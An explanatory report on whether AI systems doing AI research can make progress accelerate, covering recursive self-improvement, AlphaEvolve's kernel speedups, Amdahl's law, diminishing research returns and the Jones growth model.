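# Does AI-driven research raise the pace of AI progress?

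## What does it mean for AI research to speed up AI progress?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence improve their models by training them with more computing power and by researching how to get more out of the computing power they have. AI systems now do a good part of that research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. A better system can therefore help to build its successor, which can help to build the one after it. Some researchers expect this loop to keep accelerating progress. Others expect the research to get harder at least as quickly as AI systems get better at it, in which case the loop would only sustain progress for a while.

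### How a model gets better

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An improvement usually starts as an idea, such as a different way to structure the model, a cleaner collection of texts, or a better rule for adjusting the numbers. Researchers try the idea on a small model first, because a small model trains quickly and a frontier training run can take three months or more. They test promising ideas at larger scales and use the best ones in the main training run. In the next stage, called post-training, the company teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, often by letting it attempt tasks with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Researchers evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves throughout the process.

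Most of the work of developing an AI model happens before the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that never fed directly into a public product.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the role of AI systems in AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work by the two jobs that most frontier companies hire for. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI systems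 have helped most with the engineering. They also filter training data and grade other models' answers on a huge scale, and one participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic put the boundary in much the same place a year later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI to sort the work of the company's coding agents into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, can match or beat skilled humans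 at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing goals. Both companies are describing their own products, but neither claims to have automated the choice of what to work on.

### What there is to measure

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year.

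Companies also buy more chips. Effective compute is A times physical training compute, so it includes both sources of growth. If A triples in a year while physical compute quadruples, which is close to the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, effective compute grows twelvefold. This calculation is only accurate if a given algorithmic gain is worth the same factor at every scale. That may not be true, since one of the studies Cunningham and colleagues cite found faster algorithmic progress in large models than in small ones.

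Research effort, R, consists of the human researchers, AI systems, and experiment compute used to find improvements. To combine these into one quantity, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. For example, if a laboratory splits its research budget equally between people and experiment compute, then doubles the people and quadruples the compute in one year, its research effort grows about 2.8-fold, the geometric mean of 2 and 4.

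A measures cost, but a reader new to the field will more likely want to know what the models can do. Two common measures of this exist, both with known flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The time horizon, published by the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour ones two years later.

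A time horizon grows by multiplication, like A, while the ECI behaves more like a logarithm. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, whether the starting point is low or high. If the ECI rises by the same number of points each year, effective compute is therefore growing by a constant percentage each year.

### Level, pace and acceleration

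Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims: that AI contributes to AI progress, that AI has raised the pace of progress once, and that AI makes the pace keep rising. To see how these claims differ, suppose A starts at 1 and grows by the following hypothetical factors over three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 3x | 3x | 3x | 27 |
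| One step up | 3x | 4x | 4x | 48 |
| Rising pace | 3x | 4x | 6x | 72 |

The last column gives the level, the yearly factor is the pace, and acceleration is a change in that factor. In the first row, A gains 2, then 6, then 18, so the line gets steeper on an ordinary graph even though the pace stays constant. AI systems may still be contributing a great deal in that row. If the research had become harder, people working alone might have managed only 2x by the third year, with AI making up the difference. So even strong evidence that AI does a large share of the work doesn't establish that progress has sped up.

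In the second row, everyone adopts something useful and the pace settles at a higher level. The third row is the only one in which each year's improvement increases the pace further. The second and third rows are identical for two years (A is 12 in both), so one faster year is not enough to distinguish them.

Even the acceleration in the third row may not be self-sustaining, because a company could produce 3x, 4x and 6x by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. In self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising with no increase in human researchers or physical compute. Cunningham and colleagues test for this formally by asking whether the growth rate of A is higher when A itself is higher, with the outside inputs held fixed. An acceleration can pass this test for a time and then run out, which they call a growth spurt.

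An intelligence explosion is a much larger acceleration. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. To fit three years of progress at 3x a year into six months, A would have to grow 27-fold in half a year, an annual rate of 729x, which is far above the 6x in the table. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of an equation. This report uses the looser, physical sense below because it is more useful, except where an author means the mathematical one.

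### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea predates all of these measures. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In this scenario, an "explosive development in science" would follow.

Good (1965) gave a widely quoted form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

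The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because the pace also depends on how much more work each new design takes. Suppose the first such machine needs a year to design a successor that does research twice as fast, and each later machine doubles the speed again. If every design takes the same amount of work, the successor finishes the next one in six months, its own successor takes three, and the whole endless series fits inside two years. If each design takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubled speed and doubled difficulty cancel, and a new machine appears every year. If each design takes three times as much work, the intervals grow from a year to eighteen months and then twenty-seven, and the process slows nearly to a halt even though every machine is better than the last.

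Good's stated premises hold in all three cases, since each machine designs a better one. But the explosion happens only in the first case, so his argument also needs a premise he didn't state, that the difficulty of research grows more slowly than the ability of the researchers. That premise isn't safe to assume, because steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

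Later writers saw the need to say how much a gain in intelligence helps produce further gains, and two entries in the survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) come close to doing so. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind gets when its own work goes back into improving it. Yudkowsky's phrase is more helpful because a return can be large or small.

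### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The usual name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Yudkowsky popularised it and may have coined it. At least four senses are now in circulation:

- Any feedback from AI systems into the making of better ones. On this reading RSI is already here, and arguably has been for years.
- A compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI laboratories, with people still in charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this the "prosaic" version.
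- Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.
- An AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, which is Clark's "maximalist" version.

Headlines switch between these definitions without saying so. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for AI that designs its successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Only the definition had changed, but a reader of both could conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn a claim.

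Two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explained in a note for METR that they had stopped using "RSI" as a technical term for this reason and had switched to "self-sustaining acceleration". The change also seems right because full automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. AI systems might do all the research while the pace falls, as in the slowest version of Good's series. Or people might still choose the problems while feedback through everything else is strong enough to raise the pace. Whether AI research has become autonomous and whether its pace keeps rising by itself are separate questions that need separate evidence, and only the second is about speed.

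### The two views

The case for acceleration starts from the size of the research workforce, which now numbers in the thousands at frontier companies. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes people at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Those systems would then find ways to make their successors smarter and cheaper to run, which would enlarge the workforce again. This loop is short because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. People who find this persuasive accept that research gets harder, but they think a workforce growing this fast would more than make up for it. They argue that AI progress would surely slow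 a great deal with a tenth of today's researchers, and ask why a vast increase should do little. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed, and they accept that the gains so far fall short of the threshold.

On the other view, continued progress simply requires more and more effort. The easy improvements come first, each later one takes more research than the last, and automation supplies the extra work but not enough to raise the pace. Toner and colleagues heard several versions of this view from participants. In one, automation spreads through the laboratory, but the discoveries it yields are too small to sustain the next round, and capabilities level off fairly early. In another, AI takes over coding and experiments, but the work it can't do, such as devising a new research programme, limits the overall pace. In a third, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps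 creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Compute is a further limit, since even a million AI researchers would have to share the machines on which they test their ideas. These limits could apply even if AI is a good researcher. OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated researcher by March 2028, expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of the effort.

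## Do many small training speedups compound into an acceleration?

In a well-known case, an AI system at Google sped up its own training by about 1%. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models. A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better versions serve as examples for the next round of proposals.

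Google's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel that they use to train Gemini. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The chip works through the matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and other hardware details. Experts had already written a rule for choosing the block size. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, let AlphaEvolve search for a better rule on half of the shapes, and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

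Those two figures are consistent. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, which saves 1% of the total if the kernel originally took up about 5% of training time. The saving in labour is less certain. The paper reports that tuning work fell from several months of engineering to days, while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the same results, gives the drop as weeks to days. All of these figures are Google's own measurements.

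Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres schedule jobs. Jobs need both processors and memory, and a machine that runs out of one leaves the other idle. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula for deciding which machine should take which job. Google tested it in a simulator, installed it across all its machines, and found that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The effect is like having 0.7% more machines, most of them used for work other than training Gemini, and training itself is no more efficient.

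Larger figures have followed, though they concern single kernels or other companies' models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, probably because Klarna's code had much more room for improvement than Gemini's. The same update gives no new figure for Gemini, and Google Cloud still cites the 1%. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that MaxKernel, another Google system, made eight production kernels 2.32 times faster on average than the human-written versions. This speedup is far larger than 23%, but on a kernel that takes 5% of training time, it would cut the total by less than 3%.

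### Seventy gains of 1%

Small training speedups compound. Seventy successive gains of 1% double the speed of training, because each one multiplies the result of those before it (1.01 to the power of 70 is 2.01). If the gains only added, training would be 1.7 times as fast. People have accumulated small improvements in this way in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

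But compounding of this kind is not acceleration. If engineers find seventy such gains every year, the pace stays at 2x a year.

It also takes many 1% gains to match AI's current pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) triples each year, which is one of the lower estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for recent years. To keep that up, engineers would need about 110 gains of AlphaEvolve's size (1%) each year, or one about every three days. To raise the pace to 4x the next year and 6x the year after, they would need about 139 and then 180. An acceleration therefore requires bigger or more frequent gains. A company can get these by hiring people and buying chips, so the interesting case is the one where the gains themselves cause the acceleration.

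### When one gain helps to find the next

Suppose a 1% speedup helps researchers find an improvement they would otherwise have missed. That improvement helps them find another, and each gain is k times the size of the one before. At k = 0.5, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2%. At k = 0.9, they add up to about 10%. At k = 1, each new gain adds another 1% indefinitely. If k is above 1, the gains grow. At k = 1.1, the tenth gain is 2.4% and the thirtieth is nearly 16%.

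Researchers also make new discoveries in every generation, and each starts its own chain. The table shows how the pace changes if they contribute a new 1% gain in each generation. The figures are simple sums, which are accurate enough for small percentages.

| k | Total from a single 1% gain | Pace in the 10th generation | Pace in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | about 2% | 2% | 2% |
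| 0.9 | about 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% more every generation | 10% | keeps rising |
| 1.1 | a larger gain every generation | 16% | rises ever faster |

When k is below 1, feedback multiplies the value of each discovery by a fixed amount. At k = 0.9, the pace of progress eventually levels off at ten times what it would have been without feedback. This takes a long time, and over the first ten generations the pace climbs from 1% to 6.5%, which an observer could easily mistake for an acceleration that will never stop. A rising pace is therefore weak evidence that k has passed 1, unless the rise lasts a long time or someone can measure the feedback directly.

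Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what k depends on. He calls his version of k a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for how many people each case of a disease infects. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 2% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and integration into the next system, leaving 1%. If the same improvement makes further progress 1.25% harder, the reproduction number is 1 divided by 1.25, or 0.8, and the effects die away. In his simplest model, more staff or more chips speed up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be rapid below the threshold of 1, and a process that has just crossed it may look ordinary at first. Burtsev's model is theoretical and his numbers are illustrative,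 but Cunningham and colleagues independently derive a closely related threshold from quantities that AI companies could measure.

The reproduction number, k, is higher if companies learn from one another. Two laboratories that each have a k of 0.8 from their own gains would reach 1.1 together if each also picked up 0.3 from the other's. This is a realistic concern for kernels, since Google has published MaxKernel's code. A company that measures only its own feedback could therefore conclude that k is below 1 when it is above 1 for the industry as a whole.

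k measures how much the gains grow per generation, so their growth over time also depends on how long a generation lasts. At k = 1.1, the gains double in size about every seven generations, which takes three and a half years if a generation lasts six months but only seven months if it lasts one. Burtsev finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast the gains can grow, however much research capacity is added. Even at k = 1, the yearly pace would rise if each generation were shorter than the last. So it matters how much a training speedup can shorten a generation.

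### A speedup counts only for its share of the work

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, of which training takes 40 and everything else takes 60. If training becomes twice as fast, the cycle falls to 80 days, which makes it 1.25 times faster. If training took no time at all, the other 60 days would remain, and the cycle would be only 1.67 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the overall speedup is

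1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The law applies twice to AlphaEvolve's kernel, first to the kernel's share of training and then to training's share of the cycle. The kernel took about 5% of training time, so a 23% speedup in it cut training time by 1%. If training is 40% of the cycle, that saves 0.4 days from a 100-day cycle. A kernel that took no time would save 5% of training time and 2% of the cycle.

Repeating the same training speedup also speeds up the whole cycle by less each time. If engineers halve the 40 days of training three times, to 20, 10 and then 5, the cycle falls from 100 days to 80, 70 and 65. Those are speedups of 25%, 14% and 8%, each a little over half the size of the last. The gains shrink because training becomes a smaller part of the cycle, not because the research gets harder.

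Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same, and neither is quite true of an AI company. Researchers keep running experiments during a large training run, so speeding up a stage that nobody is waiting for may save no time. But when each experiment takes less compute, researchers may run more of them instead of finishing sooner, which improves the next model without shortening the cycle.

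The law is also a stronger objection to any one speedup than to AI assistance in general. A faster kernel speeds up one operation, while an AI system that writes code, monitors runs and diagnoses failures can shorten several stages at once. If every stage became twice as fast, the whole cycle would too. Agents seem to have reduced one small delay at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. OpenAI says attendance has declined this year and one team has stopped holding them. But the stages that AI systems can't shorten still limit the overall speedup, and these aren't necessarily the ones that take the most time today.

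### How a faster kernel could lead to the next discovery

A speedup can help later research by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If experiments use the same kernel as the final training run, a 1% cut in training time lets a company run about 1% more experiments on the same chips. The extra experiments probably matter more than the compute saved on the final run, since final runs took only around a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

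If experiment compute accounts for half of research spending, 1% more experiments raise research effort by about 0.5%. If A would otherwise have tripled over the year and discoveries rise in proportion to effort, A would instead grow by a factor of about 3.02, a further gain of just over 0.5%. This estimate is generous because it ignores duplicated work and the rising difficulty of research, and because it assumes that researchers have 1% more experiments worth running.

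Faster experiments are still useful, as an example from Amazon suggests. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran over a thousand AI agent sessions at once to write fast kernels for NVIDIA chips. They found that the search was limited more by how quickly they could make reliable measurements than by the number of agents. Repairing their testing system let them evaluate 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. This effect is harder to see across a whole company. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its available compute had also grown significantly, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from better tools.

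Speedups could also compound by improving the AI systems that do the research. An improvement can make the next model better at research, or reduce the compute needed to run it, so that the same chips support more copies. Some evidence suggests that better models find better improvements. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding fast methods of matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues replaced its mixture of large and small models with a single small one. But they ran this comparison on a mathematical problem, not on the kernel that Google uses to train Gemini.

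AlphaEvolve's faster training kernel contributes mainly through the first of these routes. It changes how the chip divides up the multiplication but not the mathematical operation, so the trained model should be just as capable. Google could use the saved time for a slightly longer training run, but at 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of effective compute, an extra 1% of compute would add only about 0.06 of a point. A faster kernel for running finished models, by contrast, can directly increase the number of AI researchers. AlphaEvolve sped up one such kernel, a version of a widely used component called FlashAttention, by 32%. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the number of extra copies depends on how much of the running time the kernel took.

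The months or weeks of engineering that AlphaEvolve saved may therefore matter more than the 1% training speedup. An engineer who no longer has to tune kernels can work on something with more room for improvement. But this benefit comes from Gemini already being good enough to do the tuning, and the faster kernel barely improves Gemini's ability to do it.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

There is also a hard limit on how fast a kernel can become. If it uses 50% of a chip's capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, it can become at most twice as fast, however capable the engineer or AI system working on it. The benchmark Qu and colleagues used to test their agents includes an estimate of this limit for each task. On single-operation tasks, their kernels are about four times faster than the benchmark's standard versions, while a perfect kernel would be about ten times faster,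 so future work can make these kernels at most about 2.5 times faster. On tasks that use low-precision arithmetic, the kernels could still become about four times faster.

The search's gains slowed well before it reached the limit. Between 73% and 85% of the rise in its scores came in the first 15% of the running time. The scoring formula exaggerates this somewhat because it flattens out at high speeds, but later attempts clearly produced smaller improvements. Despite the system's name, the better kernels also didn't lead to a better researcher. The agents built on an archive of earlier kernels, but the model behind them, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed the same throughout.

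Even without a hard limit, progress on one component can stall when another component doesn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI systems help to improve only A₂. Suppose the process AI can improve takes 90 of every 100 chip-hours and the other takes 10. Suppose also that AI makes the 90-hour process 1.5 times more efficient in one year, then 2, 3 and 5 times more efficient in the years after.

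| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for the process AI improves | 90 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Chip-hours for the other process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Growth in A over the year | | 1.43x | 1.75x | 2x | 1.67x | |

The pace of overall progress rises for three years. In the fourth it falls, even though AI is improving its own part of the work faster than ever, and from then on further improvement to that part can make the whole at most 1.2 times more efficient. During the first three years, this growth spurt looks just like an acceleration that could continue. The only warning sign is that the process AI hasn't improved grows from a tenth of the cost to half. A company could look for that sign in its own accounts long before the pace fell.

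Some factors multiply instead of adding up in this way. Training time, for example, is the number of training steps multiplied by the time each step takes. A method that halves the number of steps still halves training time after someone has made each step faster, so a limit on how fast kernels can get does not limit what researchers can gain from better data or a better learning rule.

The main reply to the argument from ceilings is that researchers keep finding new components to improve. If every component could improve by at most a factor of two, the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2 would have required nine or ten of them, each pushed to its limit, or about one every nine months for seven years. But some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. New chips also give old components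 more room to improve. The benchmark that Qu and colleagues entered times kernels on one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and software libraries don't yet use these chips' fastest features for most operations that combine several steps or work at low precision. However, this room for improvement depends on new hardware, so it can't support an acceleration with a fixed stock of chips.

The reply is convincing about the past, when people made most of the discoveries. It is less clear that AI systems can find new components as readily as they improve existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are easy to check, and kernels are close to the ideal case, because a computer can time one and compare its output with the correct answer. Judging a new model architecture takes much more compute, since its value may become clear only after training at large scale. AlphaEvolve,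 MaxKernel and CompoundingKernel all depend on quick, automatic scoring, so their success is weak evidence about research where no such score exists. If AI systems remain much better at improving existing components than at finding new ones, they will tend to use up the available headroom faster than they create it, and growth spurts are the more likely result.

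## Do ideas get harder to find, and what does that do to growth?

Most of the evidence that research gets harder comes from fields with much longer records than AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) used such records for computer chips, crops, medicine and the whole US economy. They found that in nearly every case, a fixed number of researchers can't keep up a fixed rate of improvement. The figures below come from the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017).

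### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the researchers are improving, divided by the number of researchers. If 100 people raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and forty years later it takes 400 people to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. For most fields, they estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

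The best-known result in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" concerns Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for nearly half a century only because the semiconductor industry kept adding researchers. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The table gives the results for other fields. A range means the economists measured research effort in more than one way. The last column is their estimate of diminishing returns (β), which is explained below with the Jones model.

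| | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years until the same growth takes twice the effort | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
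| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21, or never | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 | |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | 12 to 116 | |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | |

Cotton is the only crop where research may have become more productive, and only by one of the two measures of research effort. The results for medicine are also less certain than the rest. For cancer, research productivity barely falls when effort is measured by scientific publications, but falls quickly when it is measured by clinical trials. The decline is clearer for new drugs. According to the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019), research effort in the drug industry rose ninefold, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed very little trend. By 2007, research productivity had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level, although it later recovered to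 a fifth.

For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Productivity fell even though the economy kept finding new technologies to improve, from steam power to electricity to semiconductors. If these had been enough to offset the decline within each field, overall productivity would have held steady. Finding new components to improve when the old ones run out therefore may not be enough to sustain research productivity in AI either. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning would fail if all the extra research went into improving existing products while a small, constant group of people kept inventing new kinds of product as productively as ever, but they consider that unlikely.

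### The Jones model

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, published the usual model of this process in 1995. In the notation that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses for AI research, it is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how much A rises per unit of time. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, but it could also be transistor density or wheat yield. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

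The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery. In practice, people working in parallel repeat each other's experiments or race to the same result, so λ is probably lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by 52%, and multiplying effort by ten raises the rate only fourfold.

The exponent on A combines two opposing effects of past discoveries. Earlier discoveries provide better tools and methods for making later ones. But nobody can make the same discovery twice, and people tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers have already made those gains, and the next ones are harder to find.

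To see the effect on the pace of progress, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With research effort held fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 0, the growth rate stays the same. If β is 0.5, it falls to 71% of its previous value, and if β is 3.4, the estimate for the US economy, it falls to less than a tenth. When β is between 0 and 1, the amount researchers add to A each year still rises, but it shrinks as a percentage of A. When β is above 1, the amount added each year also shrinks.

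So if β is positive, a steady pace requires a growing research effort. The drop from harder ideas must equal the boost from more effort, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Bloom and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They estimate β from the same relationship, setting λ to 1. Chip density grows by about 35% a year (compounded continuously) while research productivity falls by about 7%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the economy, output grows by about 1.5% a year while research productivity falls by about 5%, so β is above 3.

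In these estimates, research productivity falls faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have much milder diminishing returns. Demand for better chips made it worth expanding research very quickly, so the industry used up its easy ideas sooner. The yearly decline in research productivity, the figure people usually quote, is therefore a poor guide to how hard ideas are to find.

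The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A grows r times as fast, so A doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### When better AI means more researchers

In all of these fields, the extra researchers came from outside; higher corn yields, for example, don't produce more plant breeders. But improving an AI system that does research also enlarges the research workforce.

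Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute to do the same work, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to A, and we can write R = cA, where c is a constant. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = δ (cA)^λ A^(−β) = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

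A now affects its own growth rate in two ways. The larger workforce multiplies the rate by A^λ, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by A^β. The result depends on the ratio r = λ/β. As A increases, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. This condition on r is the numerical form of the premise missing from Good's argument, and r plays the same role as Burtsev's reproduction number.

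Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a 1% rise in A raises the yearly improvement in A by 0.5% (1 − β), because earlier finds help with later ones. The larger workforce raises it by another 0.6%. The total is 1.1%, slightly more than the 1% needed to keep the growth rate constant, which neither loop would reach alone.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the threshold with an example that avoids exponents. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and puts a tenth of the output back in, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once the inputs reach 400, the system has to put back 4 units to grow by 1% again, which requires an output of 40. If it produces 80 instead, its inputs grow by 2%. While inputs doubled once, output doubled once in the first case (r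 = 1) and twice in the second (r = 2).

In the Jones model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for λ = 0.6 and compares it with the case where research effort never grows. The last two columns assume that the first doubling takes AI researchers 12 months.

| r | β | Each doubling takes, with fixed research effort | Each doubling takes, with AI researchers | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
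|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.68x as long | 1.11x as long | 18 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.52x | 1x | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.41x | 0.93x | 9 months | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.32 | 1.24x | 0.82x | 5.5 months | 2 months |

Growth accelerates only gradually when r is just above the threshold. At r = 1.2, A has grown about 500-fold by the start of the tenth doubling, and that doubling still takes about half as long as the first. Growth accelerates much faster at r = 1.9. In both cases the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite period, about 15 years at r = 1.2 and under 6 at r = 1.9. No real process can do this, and Forethought expects r to fall below 1 eventually as a technology nears its physical limits.

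### What the derivation assumes

Doubling A may not double the AI workforce. A measures the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one, and the two don't have to improve together. Tadepalli gives running efficiency its own exponent, η, so that the workforce grows as A^η and the condition for acceleration becomes λη > β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A has to allow at least 1.78 times as many AI researchers for progress to accelerate. If it allows only 1.5 times as many, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, just as in the top row of the table, even though λ/β is still 1.2. Assuming that the workforce doubles with A could also understate the effect on research, since a better algorithm may make each AI researcher more capable as well as reduce the compute needed to run it.

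Tadepalli has a deeper objection to treating research effort as one number, which is that it implies enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is hard to believe, and the problem matters more for AI than for corn, because most of the growth in AI research effort would come from running more copies, and extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. Whether r exceeds 1 is therefore the right test for a fully automated laboratory with no other bottleneck, but a real laboratory may fail to accelerate even if it passes.

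### Harder ideas can come with faster progress

Bloom and colleagues found that β is above 0 nearly everywhere, in fields where the supply of researchers did not depend on the discoveries. This does not refute the intelligence explosion, because β would have to be at least as large as λ to rule out an acceleration in automated research. In the row for r = 1.2, ideas get harder to find, so a fixed research effort takes 41% longer for each doubling than for the one before. AI researchers take 7% less time for each doubling, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

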